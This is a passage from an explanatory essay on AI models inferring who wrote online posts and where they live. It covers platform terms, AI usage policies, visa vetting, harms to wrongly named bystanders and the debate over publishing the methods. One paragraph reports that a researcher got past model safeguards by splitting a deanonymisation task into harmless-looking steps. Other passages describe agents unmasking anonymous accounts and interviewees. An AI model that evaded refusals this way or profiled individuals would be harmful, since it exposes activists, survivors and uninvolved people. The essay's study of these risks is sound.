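| Using geotags "to show where individuals have been over time" | Forbidden |
| Heat maps of activity by city | Allowed |
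| Background checks, surveillance and "individual profiling" | Forbidden |

X's list of sensitive information does not include age, gender or occupation, the traits in the PAN contests, but predicting them for one user would probably count as individual profiling.

X's *Geo Guidelines*, last updated on October 29, 2026, require developers to keep location data with the post it belongs to and not use it "on a standalone basis". Twitter-World and similar benchmarks separate geotags from posts to compute each user's home, so rebuilding one today would probably break this rule. The rule covers location data contained in X's content. It does not clearly cover a town that a model guesses from a remark about a ferry, although the ban on individual profiling would probably apply.

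X's documents differ on which models may be trained on its data. The summary of its developer terms prohibits training any machine-learning model except Grok, the model of X's sister company xAI. *Restricted Use Cases* mentions only "a foundation or frontier model". The summary's wording would prohibit training even a classifier based on word counts.

People who break these terms usually lose access. The terms do not bind someone who reads a profile in a browser and pastes it into a chatbot, so the AI company's rules matter more to them. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid profiling people or distributing their private or sensitive information without authorisation, as well as inferring sensitive attributes. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids tracking a person's physical location without consent.

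Such rules are difficult to enforce. Desai and colleagues found in tests that models seldom refuse requests made through the programming interface. Tianshi Li, who worked on the Anthropic interviews before Lermen and colleagues did, got past safeguards by splitting the task into steps that each looked harmless.

### Documented uses

The US State Department announced in June 2025 that it would vet the online presence of everyone applying for a student or exchange visa, and told applicants to make their social-media profiles public. Axios had reported in March 2025 that the department was starting to use AI to review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. The government already collected usernames on visa forms, so it did not need to infer who owned an account, only the owner's opinions from their posts. The June announcement gave no error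 rate. A sarcastic post, or one that quotes a slogan to criticise it, could be misread, and its author would bear the consequences.

In September 2025, after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in Utah, posts on X falsely named a retired Toronto banker as the suspect and showed his photograph, although he was in Canada, CBC News reported. The case shows how a wrong name can harm someone, as it harmed him, when it spreads faster than its correction, although the accusation did not come from an analysis of his writing.

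Lermen and colleagues used content-based inference to find the names of real people who expected anonymity in interviews that Anthropic published. They published none of the names, so the harm was limited, but someone with other motives could use the same method.

Beneficial uses often need less inference. X cites flood response in Jakarta and earthquake tracking by the US Geological Survey as good uses of its data, and neither required knowing where any particular user lived. The Jakarta project asked people who posted about flooding to send a report with their location. The earthquake system looked for sudden bursts of tweets containing the word "earthquake".

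The 2026 Reddit corpus by Hemmatian and colleagues relies on content-based inference. Researchers can use its estimates of authors' regions to relate what people write about social groups to survey results or hate-crime records. Each author has a random ID instead of a username. A wrong region label makes a state's average slightly less accurate, and nobody has to act on the label.

### Who pays for a guess

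Each wrong name affects someone who has nothing to do with the account. In the Hacker News test, the agent named about one uninvolved person for every nine owners it found. That ratio gets much worse when few accounts have a match. If one account in 100 has a match, precision is 9%, as calculated earlier, and about ten uninvolved people come under suspicion for each owner found.

These errors do little harm to the person running the software. Someone who wants to unmask a critic may be satisfied with a list that is mostly wrong, but everyone on it has to prove they are not the critic. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues found that people with an average writing style are more likely to be on such a list.

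Placing users in the wrong country also harms people. A user wrongly placed abroad may look like a foreign agent posing as a citizen. Suspending every account whose profile contradicts X's country label would punish Puerto Ricans who truthfully say they live in the United States, because the label lists Puerto Rico separately. Location also determines which police force can act against a user, so if software wrongly places an exiled dissident in the country they fled, the police there could pursue someone else with the same name.

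A correct guess can do more harm than a wrong one. Lermen and colleagues name activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers among those who depend on anonymity. If a violent former partner learns which town a survivor lives in, the survivor may have to move, and the right to correction under Article 16 does not help because the information is accurate. This outcome counts as a success in accuracy scores, so a more accurate system reduces the harm to bystanders but increases it for the people it correctly finds.

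### Whether to publish the methods

Lermen and colleagues argue that their paper adds little risk because anyone moderately skilled could already do the same with publicly available models. They say it can help users decide what to post, platforms reconsider what they make public, and organisations test interviews before releasing them. They withheld their code, exact prompts and processed data.

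The case against publishing is that the demonstration itself could help attackers. It might teach a stalker or a security service that the method works, what it costs and which stage matters most. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their paper could inspire attacks. Withholding the code may not help much, since a capable coding agent could probably rebuild a system from a description of its stages. In computer security, researchers often warn a vendor first so that it can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but there is no similar fix for posts that strangers have already copied.

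How easy the task is affects the arguments both for and against publishing. If an ordinary prompt is nearly enough, attackers learn little from publication, but withholding the prompt protects few people. If the details matter, withholding them is worthwhile, though describing the design also carries some risk. The agent's low cost and plain setup suggest that the task is easy, which favours publishing the accuracy figures and keeping the working tools private. The benefit of publishing also depends on someone acting on the warning, which platforms and publishers of interviews can still do for future data.

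Researchers who use location estimates worry that protections against attackers will also end their own work. Hemmatian and colleagues value online posts because people write them unprompted, unlike answers in a survey or experiment. They note that the Decahose, a large feed of tweets for researchers, closed in 2023, and they expect access to raw Reddit data to be limited in future. Lermen and colleagues recommend limits on bulk access, which would make such collections of posts harder to build.

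Hemmatian and colleagues also published their whole pipeline, which lets others check it but would let someone replace the state-level location model with a more precise one. The random user IDs don't fully protect the people who wrote the posts if a search for a post's wording leads back to the original. Publishing regional totals and giving only vetted researchers access to individual labels would preserve much of the scientific value, but would make independent checking slower.

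### Public figures and the law

Courts give public figures less protection because the public has an interest in what they do. In *Google Spain* (2014), the CJEU ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results about them, but their role in public life can outweigh this right. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may let private people win by proving negligence. A private person wrongly named as the author of a threat would therefore have an easier case than a wrongly named celebrity, but could collect damages only if the accuser could be found and could pay.

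People with public responsibilities have less protection, but they still have some. The Lithuanian declarations came from such people, and the CJEU limited what the state could publish about them.

The legal distinction between public figures and private people fits the accuracy results only partly. Fable 5.2 recognised the most widely read authors every time, which exposes nothing when a story was published under the author's own name. But it could probably also recognise a famous novelist's writing in an anonymous support group for alcoholics, where the public's interest in the novelist's work would be a poor reason to name them. The most active Reddit users are also easy for it to recognise, although most of them are presumably private people with a full claim to privacy. The law protects famous people less because of their role, but how easily a model can identify someone depends on how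 much of their writing, or writing about them, it has learned.
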